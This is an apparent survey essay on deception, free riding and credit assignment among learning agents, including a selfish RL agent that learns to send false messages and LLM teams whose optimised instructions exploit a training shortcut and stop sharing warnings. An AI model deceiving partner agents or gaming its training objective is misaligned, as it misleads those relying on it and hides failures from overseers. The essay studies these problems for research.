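Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put one selfish agent into a team that had already learned to communicate. In their main task, six agents explored a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells were obstacles. An agent earned a point for entering a cell that nobody had visited. Each agent saw only its surroundings and remembered only its own route, so it encoded this information as a list of numbers and sent it to the agents within range. The team trained on the sum of everyone's points.

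The researchers then froze the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent that learned how to act and what messages to send from its own points alone. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct team members' observations from their messages. Decoded by this network, the newcomer's messages were false and everyone else's were accurate. The newcomer deceived the other agents in the full sense, because its false messages also distorted their internal estimates of which cells the group had covered.

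There were two other tasks. In split coverage, only the right-hand half of the grid carried points. In path planning, 16 agents moved around a small warehouse and earned a point for every step spent at their own goal, but no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives average scores per agent:

| Task | Agent | Selfish agent's messages blocked | False messages, frozen team | False messages, retrained team |
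|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Against a frozen team, false messages raised the selfish agent's score by 128%, 229% and 112%.

The harm to the others varied much more. In split coverage, the selfish agent gained 63.3 points and its five teammates lost 63.5 between them, so the lies barely changed the total. Even a full team reward would have left the agent indifferent between these lies and silence. In the main coverage task, it gained 58.2 while the others lost 65, so a sharing weight above about 0.9 would have made the lies unprofitable. In path planning, it gained 19.9 while 15 others lost about 287, so a weight of 0.07 would have been enough.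 These figures are rough because scores varied a lot between episodes, but they suggest that no single sharing weight is right for every task.

The selfish agent ignored the other agents' points but had no incentive to harm anyone. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave it a separate half of the grid to cover and left the communication links intact, its messages made no difference to anyone's score.

When the team resumed training with the selfish agent present, the agent lost its advantage in all three tasks. It could have become honest, or the others could have stopped relying on its messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not decode any messages sent after the retraining, but the scores suggest the second is more likely, because the retrained team did no worse with the false messages switched on than with them off.

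The selfish agent ended up with less than when it couldn't send messages at all, which disbelief alone doesn't explain. The team may have learned to detect its lies, or just to exploit movement habits the selfish agent had picked up among gullible teammates. Team members probably went on trusting each other, since they scored 50.8 in split coverage, while a team without any communication had scored 38.9.

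Learning listeners therefore protected themselves without making the liar honest. Listeners can remove the benefit of lying by no longer believing the sender, but the sender then has no more reason to tell the truth than to send meaningless signals. In Mirolli and Parisi's simulations, listeners that stopped using misleading signals also lost the benefit of honest ones, until the cycle started again.

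The experiment also gave each side an unusual advantage. The selfish agent trained by using its teammates' networks to calculate how each change in its messages would change their actions. An outsider could rarely do this. The team then adapted to a liar whose way of lying was already fixed, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, warn that a filter for malicious messages can quickly become ineffective once the senders know about it and adjust.

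### Punishing lies

Listeners can punish a liar as well as ignore it. If a lie gains the sender $g$, and listeners detect it with probability $p$ and then impose a penalty $F$, lying lowers the sender's expected reward when $pF > g$. If listeners detect one lie in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter lying.

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, based their simulation on paper wasps, whose face markings show how aggressive they are. A wasp with false markings may scare off rivals, but a fight exposes the bluff. The simulation had 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. Each agent signalled a caste, truthfully or not, and 85% were liars at the start. When two agents met, one of them saw the other's signal and chose to fight or flee. Stronger castes always beat weaker ones, and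 between agents of the same caste, the richer one won.

Winners took more from losers who had lied. A top-caste winner took 75% of an honest loser's resources and all of a liar's, while a bottom-caste winner took 25% of an honest loser's and 50% of a liar's. Winners therefore gained resources by punishing liars, which avoids the usual problem of finding agents willing to punish at a loss to themselves. Agents had no memory, reputation or kin. When one ran out of resources, its replacement copied the signalling strategy of the richer of two agents from the same caste.

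At these penalties, lying almost disappeared over two million encounters. With all the settings halved, the middle caste became honest, but about a third of the top caste were still lying at the end. Top-caste agents lose only to richer members of their own caste, so they are seldom penalized. At a tenth of the original settings, lying in the top caste didn't decline.

This last result is weak evidence about punishment, because on average only one top-caste agent died in each run, too few for selection to have much effect. Clark and Kimbrough had reduced the starting resources, the cost of fleeing and the losses of honest agents along with the penalty for lying.

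A more basic problem is that, as Clark and Kimbrough describe the model, an agent's own lie never earns it anything, because each encounter changes the resources of only the agent that receives the signal and decides whether to fight. They suggest that the remaining liars occupy a niche in which occasional deception benefits the liar, but slow selection against useless lying could leave the same number of liars. The simulation is better evidence that penalties fall unevenly on strong and weak liars than a guide to how large a penalty has to be.

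### Reputation and repeated meetings

Reputation lets agents avoid or penalise a liar that has never deceived them. It also makes learning harder for each agent, because the consequences of an action arrive late and through third parties.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied this problem in a donation game. One agent decides how much to give another, and giving reduces its own reward. The recipient then rates the donor from 0 to 1, and later partners can see the rating. The rating affects the rater's own reward only through a chain of later decisions by other agents.

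Four standard learning methods failed whenever the best policy depended on the partner's reputation, settling on constant behaviour such as giving nothing to anyone. In the new method, an agent builds models of the other agents from their public behaviour and uses them to calculate how an action or rating will affect its own future rewards. The agent learned whom to help and how to rate them from its own reward alone, without being told which ratings meant "good", and reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation.

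However, the other agents followed fixed social norms. The experiment shows that a selfish learner can fit into a society that already rates its members sensibly, but not that a population of such learners would build that society or keep its ratings honest. Lin, Poupart and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learners didn't develop cooperation through reputation from scratch, and the researchers had to plant agents with fixed strategies or add a bonus.

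A reputation system moves the problem of honesty from the original messages to the ratings, because agents can falsify ratings or stage good behaviour when others are watching. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, players cooperate with, refuse or punish partners according to their reputations, and deception makes cooperation less stable.

Agents that keep meeting the same neighbours may not need ratings. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 agents could announce that they would cooperate, or say nothing, before playing a donation game. The announcement was cheap talk, and one of the eight strategies was to announce cooperation and then always defect. Agents mostly copied neighbours that did better, and occasionally tried a strategy at random.

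Talk helped to sustain cooperation on networks where each agent had about four neighbours, most of all when agents tried a random strategy about once in a thousand updates. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without random trials and barely rose with them. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) found the same contrast between structured and well-mixed populations.

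Networks can protect cooperators because they tend to form clusters and benefit from each other, much as relatives do when they stay close together. But Song and colleagues measured cooperation, not how often announcements were true. Their model also charges a "reasoning cost" for announcing cooperation and then defecting, while agents that announce it and always cooperate pay nothing. Wherever that cost was above zero, talk was cheap for the simplest honest agents but not for liars. (Agents that cooperated only with partners that had announced cooperation paid the cost too.)

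### Advice worth following

Economists who study information design ask what a sender should reveal if it wants the listener to act on its advice. In a standard example, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 whenever a student is hired.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this theory to learning agents. Its central condition is the obedience constraint, which requires that a listener can't do better by ignoring a recommendation:

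$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a\mid s)\,\big[r(s,a)-r(s,a')\big]\ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the sender recommends action $a$ in that state, $r$ is the listener's reward, and $a'$ is any other action the listener might take.

Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share $q$ of the weak ones. Hiring on a recommendation is worthwhile for the recruiter if $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 q \ge 0$, so $q$ can be as high as one half. This leaves three main possibilities:

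| Letters | Professor's average reward | Recruiter's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All strong students and just under half the weak ones | Just under 0.67 | Just above 0 |

With the last kind of letter, almost half of the students that the professor recommends are weak. The recruiter is still right to follow the advice, because hiring nobody would be slightly worse. Advice can therefore be worth following even when nearly half of the recommendations are misleading.

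All three outcomes appeared in training. Senders that learned from their own reward by ordinary methods ended up writing uninformative letters. Adding the obedience constraint produced the best outcome for the professor. DIAL, an older method in which the sender learns entirely from the listener's reward, produced honest letters.

Partial reward sharing wouldn't have made the professor honest either. If the professor gave the recruiter's reward a weight of $w$, getting a weak student hired would still be worth $1-w$ to the professor, which is positive for any $w$ below 1.

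Lin, Li and colleagues measured honesty as the absolute difference between the probability of sending a given symbol for a strong student and for a weak one. This gap is 0 for uninformative letters, 0.5 for the professor's best policy and 1 for full disclosure. They ignored the sign because the symbol 1 came to mean "strong" in some runs and "weak" in others, and the recruiter learned whichever code the professor used. The gap therefore measures how informative the letters are, and a fully disclosing professor that suddenly reversed its code would still score 1 while misleading the recruiter every time.

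The letters became more honest when the researchers required the recruiter to gain by a margin, and when they penalised violations more heavily. The arithmetic of the example shows why a margin helps. The recruiter's average gain is $(1-2q)/3$, so guaranteeing it at least 0.2 per student means that the professor can recommend no more than a fifth of the weak ones. Only a guarantee of the full 0.33 forces complete honesty. (The margin in the training objective is on a different scale.)

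This method resembles reward sharing because the penalty enters the sender's training objective, and its size depends on what the listener would lose by following the advice. The penalty works like a sharing weight that applies only when the advice isn't good enough for the listener. The sender also trains with access to the listener's policy and an estimate of the listener's rewards. An engineer who controls the sender's training can arrange this, but a listener dealing with somebody else's agent can't.

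The classical theory avoids this by assuming that the sender commits to a policy and truthfully announces it in advance. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) kept that assumption in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* and let both sides learn from their own rewards. The professor fixed its policy for 50 letters at a time, and the recruiter could see the policy. The professor learned to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or to do the same with the two signals swapped. The professor's average reward was 0.54 and the recruiter's was 0.06. Commitment made the letters informative, but the professor got nearly all the benefit.

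If the sender doesn't announce its policy, the listener has to learn it from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that the sender must then balance hiding information against making its policy easy to learn. The listener can also bargain. Lin, Li and colleagues note that a far-sighted recruiter might refuse to hire anyone for a while to force the professor to reveal more, even though the professor's letters are already worth following.

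Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender charge for advice. The receiver moved around a grid collecting apples and could see only about a tenth of it. The sender saw everything but couldn't move, and in one version it valued apples and diamonds equally, while diamonds were worth nothing to the receiver. Under a contract, the sender took a share $c$ of the receiver's reward:

$$R_S' = R_S + cR_R \qquad\qquad R_R' = (1-c)R_R$$

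The sender's reward has the same formula as with a sharing weight of $c$, except that the sender's share is deducted from the receiver's reward. The contract improved the advice. The receiver collected 59 apples and 23 diamonds, compared with 53 and 45 when it got advice without a contract. But the sender usually demanded at least 80% of the receiver's reward, so the reward the receiver kept fell from 33.2 to 5.5. This was still better than the −20.8 it averaged on its own. A receiver that could see half the grid kept much more, 20.8, because it needed the advice less. Sreenivas and Larson assume that both sides honour the contract, so it depends on outside enforcement.

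### Paying for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for messages that changed what others did. Agent $k$'s bonus for a message $m_k$ is

$$\text{bonus}_k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j\mid m_k,s_j)\ \big\|\ p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first term is the probability of each action by listener $j$, given the message and what $j$ can see, $s_j$. The second is the average of those probabilities over the other messages $k$ might have sent. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, so $k$ earns no reward for a message that the listener ignores.

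The bonus trained only the part of the network that chose messages, while the part that chose actions learned from the agent's own score in the game. The researchers used two games in which agents gather apples and do better as a group if they restrain themselves or share the chores. For most of training, agents with the bonus collectively earned more than agents without it, which showed almost no sign of using messages to coordinate. In one game, the best setting trained the message part on the bonus alone.

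Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful. A listener can ignore messages and learns from its own reward, so it will respond only to those that help it earn more. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, they found that agents more open to influence also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a run in which learning simply went well would probably have both more influence and higher scores.

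One gap in the argument is that it depends on listeners having already learned which messages to ignore. Blumenkamp and Prorok's frozen team responded strongly to false messages, so the bonus would have given the liar a large reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. In their games the same agents kept meeting, so a liar would lose its influence over time, but they say this may not hold for one-off encounters.

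The other gap remains even when listeners learn perfectly. A listener follows messages that help on average, and the professor's letters can do that while often being false. Suppose the professor earned only the influence bonus. The recruiter hires exactly the students the professor recommends, so the average bonus is largest when the recruiter's decision is hardest to predict without the letter, which happens when the professor recommends half of all students. Only a third are strong, so the professor would also recommend a quarter of the weak ones. The professor would earn the same bonus by recommending only the strong students as by adding half of the weak ones, because the recruiter's decision is equally hard to predict whether a third or two thirds of the students are recommended.

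The bonus is better suited to getting agents out of babbling, because it rewards them when others respond to their messages. An agent can calculate the bonus from its own predictions of what the others will do, without seeing their rewards. In these games, agents with the bonus collectively earned more than the best earlier agents, which could see each other's rewards.

### What the setting has to supply

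Unrelated robots in Floreano's arena had almost no memory and no way to recognise one another, so they could use almost none of these methods. Listeners that learn need feedback often enough to adjust before the sender changes its lies. Punishers must be able to identify the liar and take something from it. Reputation requires lasting identities and gossip that is more reliable than the signals it concerns. An obedience constraint requires control over the sender's training. The influence bonus also has to be built into training, and it is safest when the same agents meet repeatedly. Persuasion and contracts need a sender that can commit itself in advance.

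Most of these methods deal with false signals, but the robots' main tactic was to keep their lamps dark at the food. Listeners can't disbelieve a signal that was never sent, and they can't punish a robot for withholding it unless they discover what the robot had found. Clark and Kimbrough's agents always had to signal something, so they couldn't stay silent. A professor that advises against every student satisfies the obedience constraint without revealing anything. Contracts and the influence bonus do give an agent a reason to speak. A contract rewards the agent when its advice raises the listener's reward, while the bonus rewards any message that changes what the listener does, whether or not the message is true.

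## Why a shared reward can leave messages uninformative

Contracts, penalties and influence bonuses are for agents that keep separate rewards. An engineer who controls all the agents can more simply give them a team reward. An agent that shares all its listeners' gains and losses can't benefit from misleading them unless the lie raises the team's total. But it may still never learn which messages are worth sending, because the effect of a single message is hard to see through the noise in the whole team's score. Agents may also free ride, because finding out something worth saying may take more effort than an agent's share of the benefit justifies.

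### One message in a noisy total

Suppose that a certain message raises the team's score by 0.1. Each member's own score also varies from episode to episode for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. In a team of $n$ agents these independent variations add up to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging over $N$ episodes reduces it to $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is as small as the effect of the message when

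$$N = \frac{n \times 1^2}{0.1^2} = 100n$$

That makes 100 episodes if only one agent's luck affects the score, 400 for a team of four and 1,600 for a team of sixteen. An agent would need several times as many to detect the effect fairly reliably, but the number would still grow in proportion to the team's size. Rewarding agents with the mean of the team's rewards instead of the sum doesn't help, because it divides the effect and the noise by the same number.

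Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved a general version of this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that learn only from a global reward need, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, while algorithms that can also use local rewards need a number that grows only logarithmically. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding approximation for policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, in which the variance of an agent's learning signal is its own exploration noise plus $n-1$ times the noise from each other agent. Group selection among unrelated robots had a related weakness, because poor foragers could become parents by being in good colonies.

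Learning which message to send is harder than learning most other actions because a message affects the score only through a listener. If the listener acts on the message half of the time, the average effect falls to 0.05 and the sixteen agents need 6,400 episodes. If the listener ignores messages, they have no effect, and the sender learns nothing however many episodes it plays. The agents are then stuck in the babbling equilibrium of the Lewis game. They can leave it only by changing together, and noise makes that harder.

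*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difficulty partly to this need for speaker and listener to explore together. It adds training terms that favour positive signalling and positive listening, and agents trained with them performed better in both a simple one-step task and a longer one. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (Vanneste and De Schepper, 2020) also treats credit assignment and unresponsive listeners as separate obstacles. It uses one method to identify which messages helped and another to make agents easier to influence.

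Such biases get agents to use a channel, but they do not make the messages honest or useful. A speaker can satisfy the signalling term with any code that varies with its observations, and a listener can satisfy the listening term by reacting to messages in a harmful way. Training on the team reward still has to correct these behaviours, which is easier once messages have some effect.

### Paying to find something out

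An agent often has to do some work before it has anything to report. Suppose that gathering a fact lowers the finder's own reward by 0.2 and earns the team a reward of 1, split equally among its members. In a team of four, the finder's share is 0.25, so it gains by gathering the fact. In a team of eight, its share is 0.125, so it does better to leave the work to others. The team's reward is five times the finder's deduction in both cases, but a member gains by gathering the fact only if the team has fewer than five members.

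The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 as moral hazard in teams. In Malenfant's summary (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026), an effort that adds $\Delta Y$ to the team's output at a cost of $c$ is worthwhile for the team if $\Delta Y > c$, but an agent that receives a share $\alpha$ of the output will make the effort only if $\alpha\,\Delta Y > c$. Holmström showed that if nobody can observe individual effort and the shares must add up to the whole output, no way of dividing the output generally makes everyone work as much as they should.

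This result need not hold for learning agents, because a reward is a number used in training and an engineer can give the same number to every agent. An employer could not pay every worker the firm's whole output. If each agent's reward is the full sum of all scores, costs included, gathering the fact raises that reward by $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ in a team of any size. The finder therefore benefits from gathering the fact whenever the team does.

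Rewarding each agent with the full sum removes free riding but leaves the noise. If the fact adds only 0.3 to the team's reward, gathering it still yields a net 0.1, and sixteen agents again need 1,600 episodes. The sum also has to include the agents' penalties. If each agent is penalized only for its own long outputs, for example, it again has a reason to leave the communication to others.

Researchers often use "free riding" for both problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing and gets equal credit, among the recurring failures of language-model teams with shared rewards. But an agent that receives the full sum of the team's rewards gains from being idle only if its work takes more effort than it is worth. If it is idle anyway, it has probably failed to learn that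 its work matters.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) gives an example with two language models, one that planned and one that reasoned. After joint training, the reasoning model often left its intermediate steps blank and contributed much less relative to its partner than in an untrained pair. The blank steps led to wrong answers, which looks more like a learning failure than an agent profiting from its partner's work.

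### Sharing schemes compared

The full sum is one of several ways to share rewards. An engineer can also use a weighted mix, with a sharing weight $w$ below 1, or divide the population into teams and share rewards only within each team. A difference reward gives an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

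Here $G$ is the team's score, $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what the others did, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces $a_i$, such as doing nothing.

The table applies these schemes to sixteen agents. The liar gains 1 from the lie, and the victim loses 3. The agent that finds the fact loses 0.2, and the population gains 1, split equally. The last column uses the earlier noise calculation for a message worth 0.1 to one other agent.

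| Scheme | Reward of agent $i$ | Change in reward from lying | Change from gathering the fact | Episodes to notice the message's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $R_i$ | +1 | −0.14 | Never |
| Full sum | $\sum_j R_j$ | −2 | +0.8 | 1,600 |
| Weighted mix, $w = 0.5$ | $R_i + 0.5\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$ | −0.5 | +0.33 | 1,900 |
| Teams of four | $\tfrac14\sum_{j \in T_i} R_j$ | −0.5 against a teammate, +0.25 against an outsider | +0.01 | 400 for a teammate, never for an outsider |
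| Difference reward | $G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$ | −2 | +0.8 | 100 or fewer |

When each agent receives the sum of all agents' rewards, no agent has a motive to tell a lie that lowers the total. An agent would still benefit from a lie that raised its individual reward by 3 and lowered the victim's by 1. It can also benefit from a false signal that makes a listener act better, such as reporting poison to a partner that ignores milder warnings.

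With a weighted mix, the lie in the table no longer benefits the sender once $w$ exceeds one third. But lowering $w$ makes it harder to learn to inform others, because it reduces both the others' noise and the benefit of the message, while the sender's own noise stays the same size. The number of episodes needed is $100(1/w^2 + n - 1)$, which rises to 3,100 at $w = 0.25$. A moderate weight may therefore be enough to discourage lying but still make it hard to learn to send informative messages.

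Dividing a population into teams reduces the noise in each agent's reward, because the reward no longer depends on most of the population. But agents then have the same reasons to mislead those outside their team as they would under individual reward, and no reason to inform them.

Difference rewards come closest to solving both problems. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so $D_i$ ranks its actions exactly as the team's score does. *COSAC* (2026) calls a reward with this property factored, and proves that a reward has it if the subtracted term depends only on what earlier agents did. The motive to lie is therefore the same as with the full sum. The subtraction also cancels most of the other agents' luck, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains in an early account of the idea. In the example, 100 episodes are enough if the comparison removes the sender's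 whole contribution, and fewer are enough if it removes only the message.

Calculating a message's difference reward requires letting the listeners act again without having heard the message. If the other agents' actions stayed fixed, deleting a cheap-talk message would change nothing, so every message would get a difference reward of zero. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a well-known method based on difference rewards, accounts for later reactions by comparing estimates of future reward. *SCoUT* (2026) applies the idea directly to messages. It removes one sender's message from a recipient's mailbox, keeps all the others, and credits the sender with the estimated difference.

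Unlike the influence bonus, the difference reward credits a speaker only for changes in the listener's behaviour that raise the team's score. A false alarm that makes everyone flee would earn the influence bonus but not the difference reward.

The choice of default also matters, because silence can carry information. If listeners have learned to treat a dark lamp as a sign of safety, deleting a warning leads them to believe they are safe, so the warning gets more credit than it would if they didn't know either way. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative that compares the reward for an action with the average reward across the actions the agent's own policy might have chosen. Under this method, a sender that always sends the same signal would earn nothing for it.

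Difference rewards depend on knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which usually requires a simulator or a learned estimate. While listeners still ignore messages, a correct estimate will show that no message makes any difference, so difference rewards can't establish communication by themselves.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of dividing credit among language models and, on its stricter measures, got better results from difference rewards than from equal shares. The Shapley value instead averages an agent's contribution over all the smaller teams it might have belonged to. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes it for language-model teams, partly because it gives a harmful agent a negative share. The Shapley value would also split the credit between two agents that report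 the same fact, whereas a difference reward gives them none. But it lacks the guarantee that makes difference rewards safe against lying, because an agent can raise its Shapley value by becoming more useful to smaller teams that exist only in the calculation, even if it slightly harms the real team.

### Smaller teams

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) tested teams within a population. The agents had no communication channel, so the results concern credit and cooperation but not honesty.

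In Cleanup, six agents shared a map with a river and an orchard. An agent earned a point for each apple it picked, but apples grew only if agents kept the river clean, which earned nothing. Agents with individual rewards mostly stayed in the orchard, and few apples grew. They did much better when all six shared rewards as one team. They did better still when split into two teams of three or three teams of two, although they had no stake in the other teams' apples.

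Smaller teams divided the work more efficiently. When all six agents were on one team, four usually cleaned and two picked apples. When they were split into smaller teams, usually only two cleaned, which was enough to keep the apples growing, and the other four picked. The improvement wasn't equally fair to everyone, because in the version with three pairs, one pair picked apples and relied on the other two to clean. Teams were now free riding instead of individuals, but the population still earned more than when everyone shared all rewards.

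The researchers also had 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma against random opponents. Cooperating cost an agent $c$ and gave the opponent a benefit $b$. An agent that doesn't know which team it will face, but meets a teammate with probability $\nu$, should cooperate if

$$\nu \geq \frac{2c}{b+c}$$

With five teams, $\nu$ was 0.2. At a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.67 for a benefit of 2 and 0.33 for a benefit of 5. Both are above 0.2, so agents had reason to defect in either case. They could also see which team an opponent belonged to, so they could cooperate with teammates alone. They did this when the benefit was 2, but learned to cooperate with everyone when it was 5.

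Radke and colleagues see this as an emerging convention of cooperation, but noise might also explain it. Defecting against an outsider raised an agent's payoff by 1 in both cases, and the team reward divided that gain among six teammates. The larger benefit made everyone's payoffs vary more, so the gain was harder to notice. If noise is the explanation, a noisy team reward can hide the gain from exploiting others just as it hides the gain from helping them.

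*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, a later paper by Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), examined why team size matters, again without allowing communication. In its simplest example, visiting one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. A lone agent gets nothing for the first step, but an agent with a teammate waiting at the other place immediately gets a share of the reward and can learn that the first step is useful. The paper proves that in such an environment, more teammates make this more likely.

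They also concluded that the information in the team reward tends to zero as the team grows, because the mean of many scores settles near a constant. But the difficulty is that each agent accounts for a smaller share of the reward's spread, as in the calculation with sixteen agents. The shrinking of the spread isn't itself a problem, since anyone who knows the team's size can recover the sum from the mean.

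In experiments, small teams did best. A lone agent in a four-state version of the example earned 25.2% of the best possible reward, and a pair earned 66.5%. As teams grew larger, agents increasingly expected the same reward whatever they did. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. Three of six agents specialised in cleaning, but two of those three tended to clean the same stretch of river. In Neural MMO, a game in which agents must gather both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

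In these experiments, larger teams also meant more agents in the environment, so crowding might explain some of the decline. The 2022 experiment is less open to this problem because its population always had six members. Neither paper suggests that a team of three or four is best everywhere, and the best size probably depends heavily on how many different jobs there are.

### Help that nobody sees

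Credit assignment can fail even in a team of two. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes two agents that each had a locked door, with one key between them. An agent got a small reward for opening its own door, and both got a larger one if both doors were opened. To earn the larger reward, the first agent had to drop the key after using it, and it gained nothing by keeping it.

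The agents saw only the nine squares around them, so an agent that found the key couldn't tell whether its partner had dropped it or never touched it. Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key in this situation a hidden gift. The agents couldn't send each other explicit messages, although one of the methods, SAF, included an internal communication network.

Agents trained with each of the standard methods tested, over ten runs per method, ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With most of the methods designed for multiple agents, they also dropped the key less often than chance. COMA and SAF failed too, even though COMA uses counterfactual credit assignment. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

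Once the researchers showed each agent its own previous action, ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to share the key, though not reliably, while the more elaborate methods still failed. A further correction to the learning rule, which accounts for how the shared reward depends on changing behaviour, made success much more consistent. This correction requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is shared.

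With only two agents, team size adds little noise, so something else must have caused these failures. Dropping the key leads to a reward only if the partner has learned to pick it up and use it. Until then, even a perfect counterfactual comparison would show that dropping it made no difference. Likewise, a message can't affect the reward until the listener has learned to respond to it. The success with action histories suggests that senders may also need a record of their past messages to connect them with later rewards, but this experiment didn't test that.

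### Gathering, telling and using

Malenfant's 2026 study does have a communication channel, a public board on which language models post notes. Each agent must choose the most valuable safe option from a list that shows every option's value but not which one is unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one is unsafe. An agent that does this loses 0.10 of its reward and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 on a task of its own. It can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice, and everyone earns another 0.50 if all the choices are correct.

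For two agents, these are the payoffs to the one choosing, if warnings are accurate and nobody can choose correctly without one:

| | Partner looks for the danger | Partner does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks for the danger | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent does its own task | 0.50 | 0.35 |

There are two equilibria, one where both agents look and one where both stay with their own tasks. The pair does better when both look, but looking is risky because it is worthwhile only if the partner looks with a probability above 90%. With ten agents, each of the other nine would have to look with a probability of almost 99%. Larger groups have a harder time because a single missing warning can lose everyone the bonus. The bonus itself doesn't shrink as the group grows, unlike the finder's share in the earlier example.

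Malenfant measured how often agents looked for the danger, how often a correct warning led to a correct choice, and how often the whole team succeeded. These are the results for some of the models in pairs, before any training on the game:

| Model | Looked for the danger | Correct warning led to correct choice | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
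| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.9% | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B IT | 77.8% | 9.2% | 0% |

Fable and Gemma would look the same if judged only by team success. Fable mostly stayed with its own task, while Gemma usually paid for the information but rarely used it to choose correctly. A stronger incentive to gather facts might help Fable but would be wasted on Gemma. Some failures were formatting errors rather than failures to cooperate, since less than half of Muse's and Fable's responses followed the required format throughout.

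Group size affected the two models differently. As groups grew from two agents to ten, Opus went from looking 90% of the time to 14.7%, and its groups of ten never succeeded. Sol still looked 96% of the time in groups of ten, which succeeded in 68.9% of games, about as expected if each agent independently got it right 96% of the time. The models had read the payoffs and weren't learning from repeated rewards, so the kind of noise calculated earlier can't explain Opus's decline, but the growing risk that another agent won't look could.

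In a further test, Malenfant removed that risk by having the partner always cooperate, and varied the cost of looking and the agent's share of the team bonus. At a cost of 0.10, the agent gains by looking if it receives more than 45% of the bonus. Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never looking just below the threshold and always looking just above it. Fable looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%, although both could work out the payoffs correctly. In their stated reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the partner first. A small share can therefore lead an agent to free ride, but does not always do so.

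Malenfant optimised the average of all the agents' payoffs, costs included, using GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to get a higher score. Maximising the average gives the same incentives as maximising the full sum. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but agents almost stopped gathering or exchanging information, and the rate at which Muse looked for the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

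The agents had learned to avoid the unsafe option without warnings. It always had the highest visible value in these games, so they could take the next best. Agents that do this and also complete their own tasks can score 1.0 each, compared with 0.55 for agents that look and warn each other. Silence was therefore the better policy on the training cases, and noise and free riding played no part.

The shortcut failed once the pattern changed. With the optimised instructions, Muse's success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the least valuable. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of the same games, respectively. Opus reached 100% in the original games with each of three optimised sets of instructions, so the team score did not show which set would still work after the change.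 Only one did, and it made Opus look every time, while the other two almost never made it look.

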